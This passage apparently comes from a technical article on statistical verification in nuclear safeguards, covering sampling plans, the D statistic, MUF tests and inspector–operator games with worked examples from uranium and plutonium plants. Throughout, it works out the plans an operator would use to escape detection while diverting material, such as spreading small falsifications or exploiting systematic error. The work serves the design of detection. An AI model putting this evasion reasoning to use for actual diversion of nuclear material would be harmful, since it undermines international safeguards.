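A plan that has a 95% chance of detecting emptied drums has only a 16% chance of detecting the operator's best alternative. Measurement error accounts for part of that 16%, since even an honest operator would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm in 106 checks, compared with zero under attribute sampling.

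The detection probability rises, falls and then rises slightly again as the operator spreads the diversion over more drums. Going from four drums to eight gives the inspector more falsified drums to find, and the instrument still detects every shortfall. Beyond 14 drums, the instrument misses most shortfalls. Beyond about 90, the chance of a reading below the threshold hardly falls any further, while the number of falsified drums in the sample keeps growing.

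A few measurements with a more precise instrument would help more than extra checks with the same one. Suppose the inspector adds eight measurements with a standard deviation of 0.5%, on drums outside the 106. Such a measurement almost always detects a shortfall of 89 g, and if 90 drums are falsified, the eight drums almost certainly include at least one of them. The operator's best plan is then to take about 300 g from each of 27 drums. The worst-case detection probability rises from 16% to about 83%, because each instrument detects falsifications that the other often misses.

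### An enrichment plant with three strata

The argument that splitting does not help the operator relied on emptied items and perfect identification. To see what happens without these assumptions, Bevill and colleagues invented a uranium enrichment plant that stores depleted, enriched and natural uranium in cylinders. They describe its numbers as representative of real calculations.

| | Depleted | Enriched | Natural |
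|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | 700 | 500 | 600 |
| Content of each | 5,333 kg uranium | 60 kg uranium-235 | 8,000 kg uranium |
| One significant quantity | 20,000 kg uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 10,000 kg uranium |
| Checks with the crudest method (δ) | 14 (15%) | 25 (15%) | 40 (15%) |
| Checks with a better method (δ) | 10 (10%) | 12 (2%) | 20 (5%) |
| Checks with the most precise method (δ) | 5 (0.5%) | 7 (0.1%) | 4 (0.2%) |

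If the operator takes a whole significant quantity from one stratum, detection is least likely for natural uranium, with a worst-case probability of 13.2%. The lower of the probabilities for the other two strata is 15.5%. If the operator may combine material from different strata, the worst case falls to 11.2%. In that case, the operator takes 0.8 of a significant quantity (59.8 kg of uranium-235) from the enriched stratum and 0.2 from the depleted stratum. The operator takes no natural uranium, although it is the weakest stratum on its own.

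The size of the cylinders explains most of this. One enriched cylinder holds 60 kg of uranium-235, so the operator can get almost 0.8 of a significant quantity by emptying just one. The inspector checks 44 of the 500 cylinders, so the risk of detection is 8.8%. To get the whole 75 kg from this stratum, the operator would have to falsify a second cylinder for the last 15 kg. Taking the 15 kg from the depleted uranium is safer, because the detection probability there for such a small amount is 2.6%. The operator avoids detection in both strata with probability 0.912 × 0.974, or 88.8%.

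The proof for emptied items holds only if the risk in each stratum rises at least in proportion to the amount taken. That condition fails here, because taking 0.8 of a significant quantity from the enriched stratum carries a risk of 8.8%, and the proof would require at least 12.6%. Bevill and colleagues concede that adding up fractions of a significant quantity in this way drastically simplifies how a state would turn the material into a weapon.

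Detection was already poor before this loss of two percentage points. In their other example, which has four strata of plutonium, the inspector detects a diversion from any single stratum with a probability of at least 90.8%. When the operator splits the diversion across strata, this falls to 84.6%, so the chance of escape rises from at most 9.2% to 15.4%. An inspector who planned each stratum separately and reported a detection probability of "at least 90%" for the whole plant would be overstating it.

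### Why the worst case is hard to find

To find the worst case, the analyst has to search all the ways of dividing M among the strata and, for each amount, all the values of r. Within a stratum, the worst-case detection probability varies irregularly with the amount taken. In the enriched stratum, it jumps at 0.8 of a significant quantity, where one cylinder is no longer enough. Elsewhere the curve has kinks where the operator's best number of items changes. It also bends upwards in some places and downwards in others, so there can be several local minima. Standard optimisation programs move downhill and may stop at a minimum that is not the lowest.

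Bevill and colleagues therefore tried every combination on a grid. With up to 100 possible amounts per stratum, the three strata gave 810,000 combinations, which a laptop tried in 15 seconds. But each additional stratum multiplies the number of combinations by up to 100, so a plant with ten strata would have too many to try.

They found a faster method by using the fact that the chance of escape is a product with one factor per stratum. For any total taken from the first two strata, only the safest division can be part of the best overall plan, whatever the operator does elsewhere. The program can therefore discard the other divisions, treat the two strata as one and add the next. This technique, called dynamic programming, gave the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of strata.

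Neither method removes the error due to the grid. The true worst case usually lies between grid points, so the calculated detection probability is too high, which favours the operator. In the plutonium example, splitting appeared to have no benefit with the coarsest grid, and the calculated probability was 90.8%. It fell to 84.6% only as the grid became finer, and Bevill and colleagues had no lower bound to show how much further it might fall.

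### Recent calculations and their assumptions

South Korea's safeguards institute has since built its own software for sampling plans. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Demonstration of SAMEVAL and MUFEVAL for National Safeguards Inspections*, tried it on a 2025 inspection of a fuel fabrication plant with 19 strata. They compared the exact hypergeometric calculation with the IAEA's approximations and with the sample sizes the IAEA used. All three gave the same total number of items to check in each stratum, including 83 in the largest. The division of these items among instruments differed in some strata, usually by one or two items. In his slides for the same conference, Lee (2026) says the exact method reduces inspection work while the approximation reduces computing time, but at this plant there was little inspection work to save.

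The Korean team had more trouble obtaining figures for the instruments' accuracy than with the formulas. The IAEA keeps its figures for the plant classified, so the team had to use other values and could not fully reproduce the agency's plan. The quality of a sampling plan depends on the value of δ, which the two sides may not agree on.

The IAEA's calculations also assume that the operator takes the same amount from every falsified item in a stratum, although a real operator need not do so. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* (2021), a simulation study with a co-author at the IAEA, first reproduced the agency's results and then dropped this assumption. It found that the effectiveness of measurements for partial shortfalls depends on the diversion plan in complicated ways. The study also replaced the normal error curve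 with one fitted to real gamma spectrometer readings, which the researchers took while removing plates from fuel elements. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines another assumption, that all items in a stratum originally held the same amount.

All these plans test each item separately. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) note in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* that the IAEA currently designs its plans for such tests. They study what happens when the inspector also uses the D statistic. An item-by-item test alone raises no alarm when a reading is two standard deviations short, even if every other reading in the sample is short by the same amount.

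## The most powerful test when every record is altered slightly

An inspector can catch falsifications too small to show up in any single reading by adding up the differences between the records and the new measurements. Suppose an operator reports the contents of 100 drums and the inspector re-measures all of them. For an unfalsified record, the difference (reported minus re-measured) scatters around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, which includes both parties' measurement errors. The operator takes 150 g from each drum, 15 kg in total, and continues to report the old contents.

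A shortfall of 150 g is less than a third of a standard deviation, so it is hard to detect in any single drum. If the inspector tests the drums one by one and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm among the 100, the detection probability is only 13%. If the inspector instead adds up the differences, the random errors partly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of 5 kg (0.5 kg times the square root of 100). The shortfalls all go in the same direction, so they add up to 15 kg. A test on the sum, with the same 5% false alarm probability, has a 91% chance of detecting the diversion.

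But the operator could have divided the 15 kg among the drums in many other ways, and the inspector needs a test that works against those too.

### The best test against a known plan

The starting point is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It applies when the inspector knows how likely each possible set of measurements is if the operator is honest (f₀) and if the operator cheats in one particular way (f₁). Among all tests with a false alarm probability of at most α, the one with the highest detection probability raises an alarm whenever the ratio f₁/f₀ exceeds a constant set by α.

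Adding a reading to the alarm set raises the probability of a false alarm by f₀ and the probability of detection by f₁, so the inspector should add the readings with the highest ratio f₁/f₀ first. Suppose an instrument shows "normal", "doubtful" or "low". For an honest drum, the probabilities of these readings are 94%, 5% and 1%. For a falsified drum, they are 30%, 30% and 40%. The ratio is therefore 40 for "low", 6 for "doubtful" and about 0.3 for "normal". An inspector who allows 1% false alarms should react only to "low", which detects 40% of falsified drums. An inspector who allows 6% should also react to "doubtful", which raises detection to 70%.

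For the 100 drums, write z_j for the difference found in drum j, and μ_j for the amount the operator took from it. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio is

Σ μ_j·z_j/σ² − Σ μ_j²/(2σ²)

The second term does not depend on the measurements. The best test therefore raises an alarm when Σ μ_j·z_j is too large, which means that the inspector weights each difference by the amount the operator took from that drum. The detection probability of this test is

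1−β = Φ(√(Σ μ_j²)/σ − U)

where U is short for U(1−α), which is 1.645 for an α of 5%.

The inspector doesn't know which weights to use, because only the operator knows the μ_j. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that the test is by definition the best one if the diversion plan is completely specified, but that the inspector cannot know the plan. Suppose a rumour leads the inspector to suspect the first 50 drums and to add up only their differences. The table compares this test with the one that adds up the differences for all 100 drums.

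| Operator's plan for taking 15 kg | Sum over the first 50 drums | Sum over all 100 drums |
|---|---|---|
| 300 g from each of the first 50 | 99.5% | 91% |
| 150 g from each of the 100 | 68% | 91% |
| 300 g from each of the last 50 | 5% | 91% |

The specialised test is better if the rumour is true, but worthless if the operator started the rumour. In that case it raises an alarm no more often than it would for an honest operator.

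### A test that works equally well against every plan

The last column of the table contains the solution. To verify this, we check that neither side can gain by changing its strategy if the other side keeps its strategy the same.

Suppose first that the operator takes the same amount, M/N, from each of the N items. By the lemma, the best test then gives every difference equal weight, so its statistic is their sum. No other test with the same α has a higher detection probability against this plan.

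Now suppose that the inspector uses the plain sum. Its average is the total of all the amounts taken, which is M under every plan, and its standard deviation is always σ√N. The operator therefore faces the same detection probability however it divides M among the items, and cannot gain by leaving the equal plan. It can't even gain by falsifying some records in the opposite direction, because it would have to take more from the other items to reach M. The equal plan and the plain sum are therefore a saddle point, with a detection probability of

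1−β = Φ(M/(σ√N) − U)

For the drums, σ√N is 5 kg and M is 15 kg, so the probability of detection is Φ(3 − 1.645), or 91%. The alarm threshold is 8.2 kg.

The operator has another reason to prefer the equal plan. Any uneven division of M has a larger sum of squares, so an inspector who learned the plan could detect it more easily. If an informant revealed that the operator had taken 300 g from each of the first 50 drums, the probability of detection would rise from 91% to 99.5%. Learning of the equal plan would not help the inspector.

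The unweighted sum of all the observations remains the right test when some items are harder to measure than others. Avenhaus and Zamir state the general result for normal errors with any covariance matrix V. The inspector uses this sum, and the operator takes from each item an amount proportional to its row sum in V, which is the item's variance if the errors are independent. The detection probability is Φ(M/σ_T − U), where σ_T is the standard deviation of the total.

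Suppose the measurements of two tanks have standard deviations of 1 kg and 2 kg, and the operator wants to take 8 kg in total. If the inspector adds the differences without weighting them, the detection probability is 97% however the operator splits the 8 kg between the tanks. A statistician would normally give precise measurements more weight. If the inspector weights the differences by their precision, the second tank counts only a quarter as much as the first, so the operator takes all 8 kg from it and the detection probability falls to 56%. At the saddle point, the operator takes 1.6 kg from the first tank and 6.4 kg from the second, in proportion to their variances.

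The idea of treating a statistical test as a game is older than nuclear safeguards. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, Abraham Wald was the first to describe statistical problems systematically as games, and he proved that a broad class of them satisfy the minimax theorem. Such games seldom have a solution as simple as an unweighted sum. This one does because the errors are normal, the operator's total is fixed and the inspector checks every item.

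### Why more measurements do not remove a shared error

The 91% also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the inspector's scale also has a systematic error, the same for every drum, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. This is a fifth of the random error on a single drum, but over 100 drums it adds up to 10 kg, twice the total random error.

The variance of the sum is now 25 + 100 = 125, so the standard deviation is 11.2 kg. To keep α at 5%, the inspector has to raise the threshold from 8.2 kg to 18.4 kg, which is more than the operator takes. The detection probability falls to 38%. The plain sum and the equal plan are still a saddle point, because the shared error affects all the drums alike.

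Checking more drums helps much less than it did before. If the inspector checks only n of the N drums, it multiplies the sum of the differences by N/n. The variance of the result is N²(σ_r²/n + σ_s²), where σ_r and σ_s are the standard deviations of the random and systematic errors. The table assumes that the operator still takes 150 g from every drum.

| Drums checked | Detection with random error only | Detection with a shared error of 0.1 kg |
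|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 28% |
| 50 | 68% | 34% |
| 100 | 91% | 38% |
| Limit if random error disappears | 100% | 44% |

With the shared error, quadrupling the number of checks raises the probability of detection by only ten percentage points. Even if the inspector could take enough measurements to eliminate the random error, the operator would still escape detection more than half the time. The probability of detection would then reach 95% only if the operator took at least 33 kg.

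The inspector can improve the chance of detection by using several scales instead of one. Suppose the inspector weighs 25 drums on each of four separately calibrated scales. The four systematic errors partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 5 kg instead of 10 kg. The detection probability rises from 38% to 68% with the same number of weighings. This only works if the shared error comes from the inspector's scale. If the operator weighed all the drums on one faulty scale, the error is already in the records, and the inspector's additional scales will not remove it from the differences.

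### The D statistic and the choice of samples

With several strata, the inspector scales up the differences in each stratum and adds the results. This is the D statistic:

D = Σ_i (N_i/n_i) × (sum of the differences found in stratum i)

Here N_i is the number of items in stratum i, and n_i is the number checked. If the operator takes the same amount μ_i from every item in stratum i, D has mean M, and its variance is the sum of N_i²(σ_ri²/n_i + σ_si²) over the strata.

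Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, give the solution when the inspector has a total time C and checking one item of stratum i takes ε_i minutes. Both sides know the measurement errors. The inspector's best sample sizes are

n_i = C·(N_i·σ_ri/√ε_i) / S, where S = Σ N_i·σ_ri·√ε_i

The inspector checks more items where there are many, where random errors are large and where a check is quick. Systematic errors do not appear in the formula, because the sample size has no effect on them. They do appear in the operator's plan, which is to take from each item of stratum i an amount proportional to

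S·σ_ri·√ε_i/C + N_i·σ_si²

The first term comes from the random error that remains after sampling, and the second from the systematic error. Together they equal N_i times the variance of the average difference in the stratum. With these amounts, the Neyman–Pearson weights are the factors N_i that the D statistic uses, so the inspector cannot improve on D. If the operator shifts material between strata, the average of D stays the same.

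The 1983 study applied these formulas to the German fuel plant. The inspector checked the seals on the uranium hexafluoride cylinders and the finished fuel elements, and used radiation detectors for the remaining five strata. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres assumed that the operator's instruments were of the same type as the inspector's and equally accurate. The table shows the solution for a goal quantity of 35 kg of uranium-235 and 1,230 minutes of measurement, with the number of checks rounded.

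| Stratum | Items | Random error per item | Systematic error per item | Items checked | Taken from each item | Taken from the stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel plates | 4,998 | 0.05 g | 0.02 g | 2 | 0.003 g | 14 g |
| Fuel rods | 147 | 0.3 g | 0.2 g | 1 | 0.014 g | 2 g |
| Pure metal | 30 | 257 g | 103 g | 30 | 111 g | 3.3 kg |
| Intermediate products | 2,539 | 9 g | 4 g | 141 | 11 g | 29 kg |
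| Waste and scrap | 76 | 37 g | 37 g | 17 | 35 g | 2.6 kg |

The operator takes over 80% of the material from the intermediate products. A shared error of less than 4 g per container adds up to 9.5 kg over 2,539 containers. The fuel plates contain almost 80 kg of uranium-235, yet the operator takes only 14 g from them because the instruments measure plates very accurately.

The detection probability is 95% for 35 kg, which is more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The standard deviation of D is 10.6 kg, and systematic errors alone contribute 10.4 kg. By the formula, detecting 34.5 kg with the same probability would take more than twice as long, and no amount of measurement would be enough for anything below 34.1 kg. For 25 kg, the detection probability can never exceed 78%.

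Better instruments help only if the inspector can use them on the right materials. The 1983 study assumed that chemical analysis, the finer method, was available for the plates, rods and metal, but not for the intermediate products. Even if chemical analysis entirely removed the systematic error for the metal, the limit would fall only from 34.1 kg to about 32.6 kg.

For the same plant, the attribute sampling plan in the previous section achieves 95% detection of 5 kg in 32 hours, but only if the operator empties whole items. It gives no protection against an operator who takes 11 g from each of thousands of containers.

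In their 1980 study, Avenhaus and colleagues called the strategy of altering every record slightly "highly artificial". They could imagine an operator building a constant falsification into the production or measurement process, for instance with a scale that always reads high. But they thought such a scheme would be very inflexible, which would expose the operator to other hazards. In many cases, an operator can also do better than the equal plan by falsifying only some of the records, since the inspector checks only a sample.

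The method can also be used outside nuclear plants. *Stratified Variables Sampling*, by Avenhaus and Canty, mentions the monitoring of air pollution from power plants, where inspectors have to measure seven constituents, each by a different method.

### Adding the evidence from the balance

So far the operator has hidden the whole diversion by falsifying records. If the operator instead lets part of the loss appear in the MUF, the inspector has to consider both D and the MUF, and the operator decides how to divide M between them.

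To combine the two figures, we need a consistent sign convention. Shipments and the closing stock carry a minus sign in the MUF, and D now has to follow the same rule. If the operator overstates the closing stock by 5 kg, the difference between reported and re-measured stock is 5 kg, but it enters D as −5 kg. In the mixed diversion from the first section, where the operator took 8 kg, the MUF was 3 kg and the containers held 5 kg less than reported. With exact measurements,

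MUF − D = 3 − (−5) = 8 kg

More generally, if the operator falsifies records by M₁ and diverts M₂ into the MUF, the average of MUF − D is M₁ + M₂ = M. The statistic is in effect the operator's MUF, corrected for the discrepancies the inspector found.

This is the same problem as the one with the two tanks. The operator divides a fixed total between two places, and a plain sum (here of MUF and −D) picks up the whole total whatever the division. The errors are correlated this time, because the operator's measurements enter both figures. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the covariance of D and the MUF equals the variance of the MUF, so

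variance of (MUF − D) = σ_D² − σ_MUF²

The combined statistic is more precise than D alone because the operator's measurement errors appear in both terms and cancel, apart from the random error added by checking only a sample.

At the saddle point, the operator puts the whole diversion into falsified records. The inspector still needs the MUF, because if the inspector tested only D, the operator would divert everything into the MUF, and the probability of an alarm would be no higher than for an honest operator.

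### One combined test or two separate ones

An inspector could instead test D and the MUF separately and raise an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. To keep the overall false alarm probability at 5%, the inspector must set each threshold higher than it would be for a single test. Avenhaus and colleagues found that the best pair of thresholds does not depend on M, and they compared the two procedures using figures for the German plant.

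In one of their examples, the standard deviation is 2.9 kg for the MUF and 7.25 kg for D, which gives 6.65 kg for MUF − D. The next table shows detection probabilities calculated from these figures, assuming that the operator takes the same amount from every item in a stratum.

| Total diversion and how the operator divides it | Combined test (MUF − D) | Two separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg, all into the MUF | 19% | 34% |
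| 5 kg, about 4 kg of it by falsification | 19% | 14% |
| 25 kg, all into the MUF | 98% | almost 100% |
| 25 kg, about 20 kg of it by falsification | 98% | 92% |

Separate tests are better when the operator falsifies little, because the MUF is the more precise of the two figures and a test on it alone is sensitive. The combined test is better when the operator falsifies a lot. Since the operator can choose how much to falsify, the tests should be compared by their lowest value in each column, which is higher for the combined test for both amounts.

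The result depends on how precise D is. If the variance of D is more than twice that of the MUF, as it is here, separate tests can do better than the combined test against some divisions of M. Below this ratio, the combined test was always better in the examples Avenhaus and colleagues found, but they could not prove this in general. If D has a standard deviation of 4 kg, for instance, the combined test has a 56% chance of detecting a 5 kg diversion.

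Apart from detection probability, an argument for the combined test is that it does not depend on the operator's systematic error. A cheating operator could overstate that error, which would raise the threshold of a separate test on the material unaccounted for (MUF).

Avenhaus and colleagues' main argument for separate tests is administrative. Plant operators sometimes test the MUF for their own purposes. If the authority then judges the same period by a statistic that also includes its own data, the two verdicts could, in an extreme case, contradict each other. The two sides would then need a complicated procedure to settle which verdict stands. Avenhaus and colleagues left the decision to practitioners. The numerical case for the combined test is strongest when the inspector fears a large diversion and has little faith in the operator's statements about accuracy.

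### Diversions spread over time

An operator can also divide M among several accounting periods. Each period has its own MUF, and the simplest defence is again to add up the MUFs. Analysts call the total the cumulative MUF.

The MUFs of consecutive periods are not independent, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If the plant overestimates this stock by 2 kg, the first MUF is 2 kg too low and the second is 2 kg too high, so the error cancels when the two are added. The cumulative MUF is therefore the balance for the whole time span, calculated from only the first opening stock, the last closing stock and the flows in between.

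Suppose that each period's MUF has a standard deviation of 4 kg, and so a variance of 16. The opening and closing stocks each contribute 6 to this variance and the flows contribute 4, with all errors independent. The cumulative MUF over n periods then has a variance of 12 + 4n, which is 20 for two periods. If the inspector tests the cumulative MUF over two periods with a false alarm probability of 5%, the probability of detecting a diversion of 8 kg is 56%, however the operator divides it. If the inspector instead tests each period separately, with the same overall false alarm probability, and the operator takes 4 kg in each, the detection probability is 33%.

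The general rule for correlated errors also gives the operator's plan. With two periods, the operator takes half of M in each. With three, the row sums of the covariance matrix are 10, 4 and 10, so an operator who wants 8 kg takes 3.3 kg, 1.3 kg and 3.3 kg in turn. A loss is harder to hide in the middle period because its stock errors cancel against those of both neighbouring periods.

Patience helps the operator, since the errors in the flows accumulate while M stays the same.

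| Periods over which the operator spreads 8 kg | Standard deviation of the cumulative MUF | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 kg | 64% |
| 2 | 4.5 kg | 56% |
| 4 | 5.3 kg | 45% |
| 12 | 7.7 kg | 27% |

A systematic error in the flow measurements would make the decline steeper, because it would grow in proportion to the number of periods.

The intermediate stocks do not affect these probabilities. By the end of the year, the inspector is no more likely to have detected a year-long diversion at a plant that takes stock every month than at one that takes stock once a year. This holds at the saddle point, where the operator has chosen its plan well. The monthly figures would help against an operator who takes everything in one month.

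To check whether the inspector would choose to wait, Avenhaus and Zamir analysed a two-period game in which the inspector may raise an alarm after either period and the timing of detection does not affect the payoffs. They proved that in equilibrium the inspector never raises an alarm after the first period. After the second, the inspector raises an alarm if the sum of the two MUFs exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the test on the cumulative MUF. Except in the "open conflict" case, this equilibrium is unique as long as the MUFs of the two periods are not too strongly correlated, which is the case when the errors in stocks and flows are independent.

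### When early detection matters

Waiting is no longer the best policy if the inspector loses more when detection is late. In Avenhaus and Zamir's game, which penalizes delay and includes an option to retreat, the inspector uses two thresholds. If the first MUF exceeds the first threshold, the inspector raises an alarm immediately. Otherwise, the inspector waits for the second MUF and compares a weighted sum of the two with the second threshold.

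The table shows the inspector's strategy in the three cases for which an earlier section gave the operator's plans and the error rates. Those error rates imply that each MUF has a standard deviation of M.

| Price of delay | First-period MUF that triggers an early alarm | Weight of the first MUF in the final test (second = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 M | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 M | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 M | 0.83 |

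When delay does little harm, an honest operator has about one chance in 2,000 of an early alarm, and the final test uses the cumulative MUF. When delay does the most harm, that chance rises to over 4%. The final test also stops being a plain sum, because the operator responds to the early test by taking less than half of M in the first period. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test against such a plan gives the first MUF less weight.

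The plain sum no longer leaves the operator indifferent between plans, so the simple argument for the saddle point fails. Avenhaus and Zamir had to solve the equations numerically, and they looked for equilibria in which a cheating operator follows a single plan. They strongly suspected that the operator mixes only this one plan with honest behaviour, and they expected threshold strategies to remain optimal with more than two periods, but they did not prove either claim.

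## Falsifying a few records heavily or many slightly

When the inspector re-measures every drum and adds up the differences, the operator gains nothing by dividing the diversion one way rather than another. If the inspector checks only a sample, the division matters because the sample may miss the drums with large shortfalls. In their 1983 study of the German fuel plant, Avenhaus and colleagues compare two kinds of plan. In Model A, the operator alters every record in a stratum by the same small amount. In Model B, the operator alters only some of the records, each by a larger amount. They add that an operator could also use other plans.

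### How concentration affects the sum of the differences

Suppose a store has 100 drums of 5 kg each, and the inspector re-measures 20 of them. For an honest drum, the difference between the record and the new measurement is purely random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The operator wants to take 30 kg. Under Model A, the operator takes 300 g from every drum, while under Model B, the operator might take 3 kg from each of ten drums.

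The D statistic is five times the sum of the 20 differences, and its average is 30 kg under both plans. Under Model A, every possible sample is short by exactly 6 kg, so D varies only because of measurement error. Under Model B, the sample contains two falsified drums on average, so the average shortfall is also 6 kg. But a sample may contain no falsified drums and have no shortfall, or contain five and be short by 15 kg.

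If the operator falsifies r of the N records, the number of falsified drums in a sample of n has a variance of n(r/N)(1 − r/N)(N − n)/(N − 1), by the hypergeometric distribution. Each of these drums adds (N/n)(M/r) to D. Multiplying the variance by the square of this amount and adding the measurement error gives

variance of D = N²σ²/n + (M²/n)·(N/r − 1)·(N − n)/(N − 1)

The second term comes from chance in which records the inspector draws. It is zero if the operator falsifies every record or the inspector checks every record. Franklin's *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic* splits the variance into the same two parts, one for sampling and one for measurement, without assuming anything about the cause of the discrepancies, which could be diversion, clerical errors or measurement errors.

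In the example, the standard deviation of D is 11.2 kg if the operator takes a little from every drum, and 21.3 kg if the operator takes 3 kg from ten. To see whom the extra spread helps, write σ₀ for the standard deviation of D when the operator is honest and σ₁ for the standard deviation when the operator cheats. The inspector has to set the alarm threshold at Uσ₀, which is 18.4 kg for a 5% false alarm probability. If D is roughly normal, then

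1−β = Φ((M − Uσ₀)/σ₁)

Concentrating the falsification in fewer records raises σ₁ and changes nothing else. If M is above the threshold, a larger σ₁ helps the operator because D falls below the threshold more often. If M is below the threshold, it helps the inspector because D exceeds the threshold more often. The effect reverses where M equals the threshold, and the detection probability there is one half.

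For 30 kg, the formula gives a detection probability of 85% if the operator takes a little from every drum and 71% if the operator takes 3 kg from each of ten. For 12 kg, spreading the diversion over all the drums is less likely to be detected (28%) than concentrating it on ten (32%). Avenhaus and colleagues explain that measurement error may hide small falsifications, so an operator who wants a small amount spreads it over many records. An operator who wants a large amount has to gamble that the inspector will not pick the falsified records.

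The switch depends on the false alarm probability as well as on M. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes a D test that raises an alarm when D exceeds three standard deviations or a similar multiple. In the example, three standard deviations are 33.5 kg, which is more than the operator takes. The detection probability is then only 38% if the operator takes a little from every drum and 43% if the operator concentrates on ten. An inspector who allows very few false alarms therefore gives the operator a reason to spread the diversion out.

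### What concentration costs the inspector at the German plant

For the German fuel plant, Avenhaus and colleagues plotted the detection probability against M for both models, and the curves crossed at a probability of one half. They could not solve the whole problem for Model B, so they assumed that the inspector would use the D test and looked for the best sample sizes and falsification plan. Their solution holds only under a condition that puts the detection probability above one half, where Model B is the better choice for the operator.

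In this solution, the operator falsifies half the records in every stratum. The inspector divides the effort among the strata in the same proportions as under Model A, but needs more effort in total. The table shows the effort required to detect 35 kg of uranium-235 with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Method of measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation detectors, five strata | 1,230 minutes | 1,860 minutes |
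| Chemical analysis, three strata | 0.3 analyses | 4.1 analyses |

When the inspector uses radiation detectors, concentrating the falsification in a few records barely widens the spread of D, from 10.5 kg to 10.7 kg, because the inspector checks hundreds of items. The inspector's work still increases by half, because extra checks reduce only the small random part of the spread.

Chemical analysis is so accurate that a single analysis would be more than enough under Model A, where every piece of metal is over 1 kg short. (The required sample size is a fraction because the formulas treat sample sizes as continuous.) Under Model B, a single analysis would miss the falsified records half the time.

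The result that the operator falsifies half the records needs some caution because the total M is fixed. An operator who falsifies fewer records therefore takes more from each, and by the variance formula above, the spread of D keeps growing as r falls. D would vary most with half the items falsified if the amount taken from each falsified item were fixed instead.

The plant's metal stock illustrates the difference. It consists of 30 pieces of 3.6 kg each and receives nearly all of the four analyses. If the operator takes 2.3 kg from each of 15 pieces, four analyses of metal have a 5% chance of missing every falsified piece. If the operator instead removes ten whole pieces, which yields slightly more uranium, that chance rises to 18%. Four analyses therefore do not guarantee 95% detection against every version of Model B.

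Avenhaus and colleagues also let the inspector use both methods, with one D test for the chemical analyses and another for the radiation measurements. Under Model B, 22 analyses and 313 minutes of radiation measurements are enough to detect 40 kg with 95% probability. For 35 kg, the formula requires the same 22 analyses but 215,000 minutes of radiation measurements, again because of the systematic error. That is about six times as long as it would take to measure every item in the five strata once.

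### The sum test and the item-by-item test compared

An inspector worried about large shortfalls in a few drums can test each drum separately. In the store of 100 drums, suppose the item-by-item test raises an alarm if any of the 20 checked drums is more than 1.5 kg short, which is three standard deviations. The false alarm probability is about 3%, compared with 5% for the sum test. The operator takes 30 kg in every row of the table.

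| Drums falsified | Taken from each | Detection by the sum test | Detection by the item-by-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 kg | 85% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.6 kg | 82% | 30% |
| 20 | 1.5 kg | 76% | 89% |
| 10 | 3 kg | 69% | 90% |
| 6 | 5 kg | 65% | 75% |

These figures are averages over the possible numbers of falsified drums in the sample, each weighted by its exact probability, as Bevill and colleagues do for item-by-item tests. With ten falsified drums, the sum test's detection probability is 69%, slightly less than the 71% from the normal approximation. An alarm in the item-by-item test counts as detection only if the drum is actually short.

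The item-by-item test again misses most small shortfalls. But if ten drums are each 3 kg short, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and the test almost never misses a shortfall of that size.

The sum test is weaker here because one falsified drum in the sample does not reliably trigger it. A shortfall of 3 kg adds 15 kg to D, which is below the threshold of 18.4 kg, so whether there is an alarm depends on the errors on the other 19 drums.

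An operator who knows which test the inspector uses can exploit its weakness. The operator empties six drums if the inspector uses the sum test, with a 65% risk of detection, and takes a little from every drum if the inspector uses the item-by-item test, with a 15% risk. In this example, an inspector who has to choose one test is much safer with the sum test.

Systematic error reduces the sum test's advantage. If all the differences share an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, the sum test's probability of detecting small shortfalls in every drum falls from 85% to 64%. The item-by-item test still detects 3 kg shortfalls in ten drums with a probability of about 90%, because a 0.1 kg error has little effect on the test of a single drum.

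### When the sum is no longer the best test

The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why each test works best against a different plan. Suppose the inspector knows that the operator has taken an amount μ from a share p of the drums, but not which drums. If the sample is a small part of the store, each checked drum is short with probability p, almost independently of the others. The best test then gives each drum a score and adds up the scores. For a drum with a measured difference z, the score is

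log(1 − p + p·exp(μz/σ² − μ²/(2σ²)))

If p is 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the score is linear in z and the best test is the plain sum. If μ is small compared with σ, the score is nearly linear for any p.

If the operator takes 3 kg from one drum in ten, the score is far from linear in the measured shortfall. A drum that measures 2 kg short scores 3.7, but one that measures 1 kg short scores −0.1, the same as a drum that measures full, because a 1 kg shortfall is more likely to be a measurement error on an untouched drum than the reading of a drum missing 3 kg. The inspector should in effect look for drums that measure more than about 1.5 kg short, as the item-by-item test does.

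But the inspector does not know p and μ, and the operator can change them. Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, investigated when the D test is still the best choice. They proved that it is best if the inspector checks all the records or only one. For any sample size in between, they showed that it is best if the total falsification is small. When the inspector checks two records out of three, they found strong numerical evidence that the D test is no longer best if the total falsification is large.

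If the inspector makes only one check, there is only one difference to judge. A larger difference is more suspicious whatever the operator's plan, so the best test compares the difference with a threshold. The operator's best plan still depends on M. Suppose there are three storerooms, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg and the false alarm probability is 5%.

| Total diversion | An equal amount from each room | Everything from one room |
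|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 26% | 34% |
| 9 kg | 91% | 37% |

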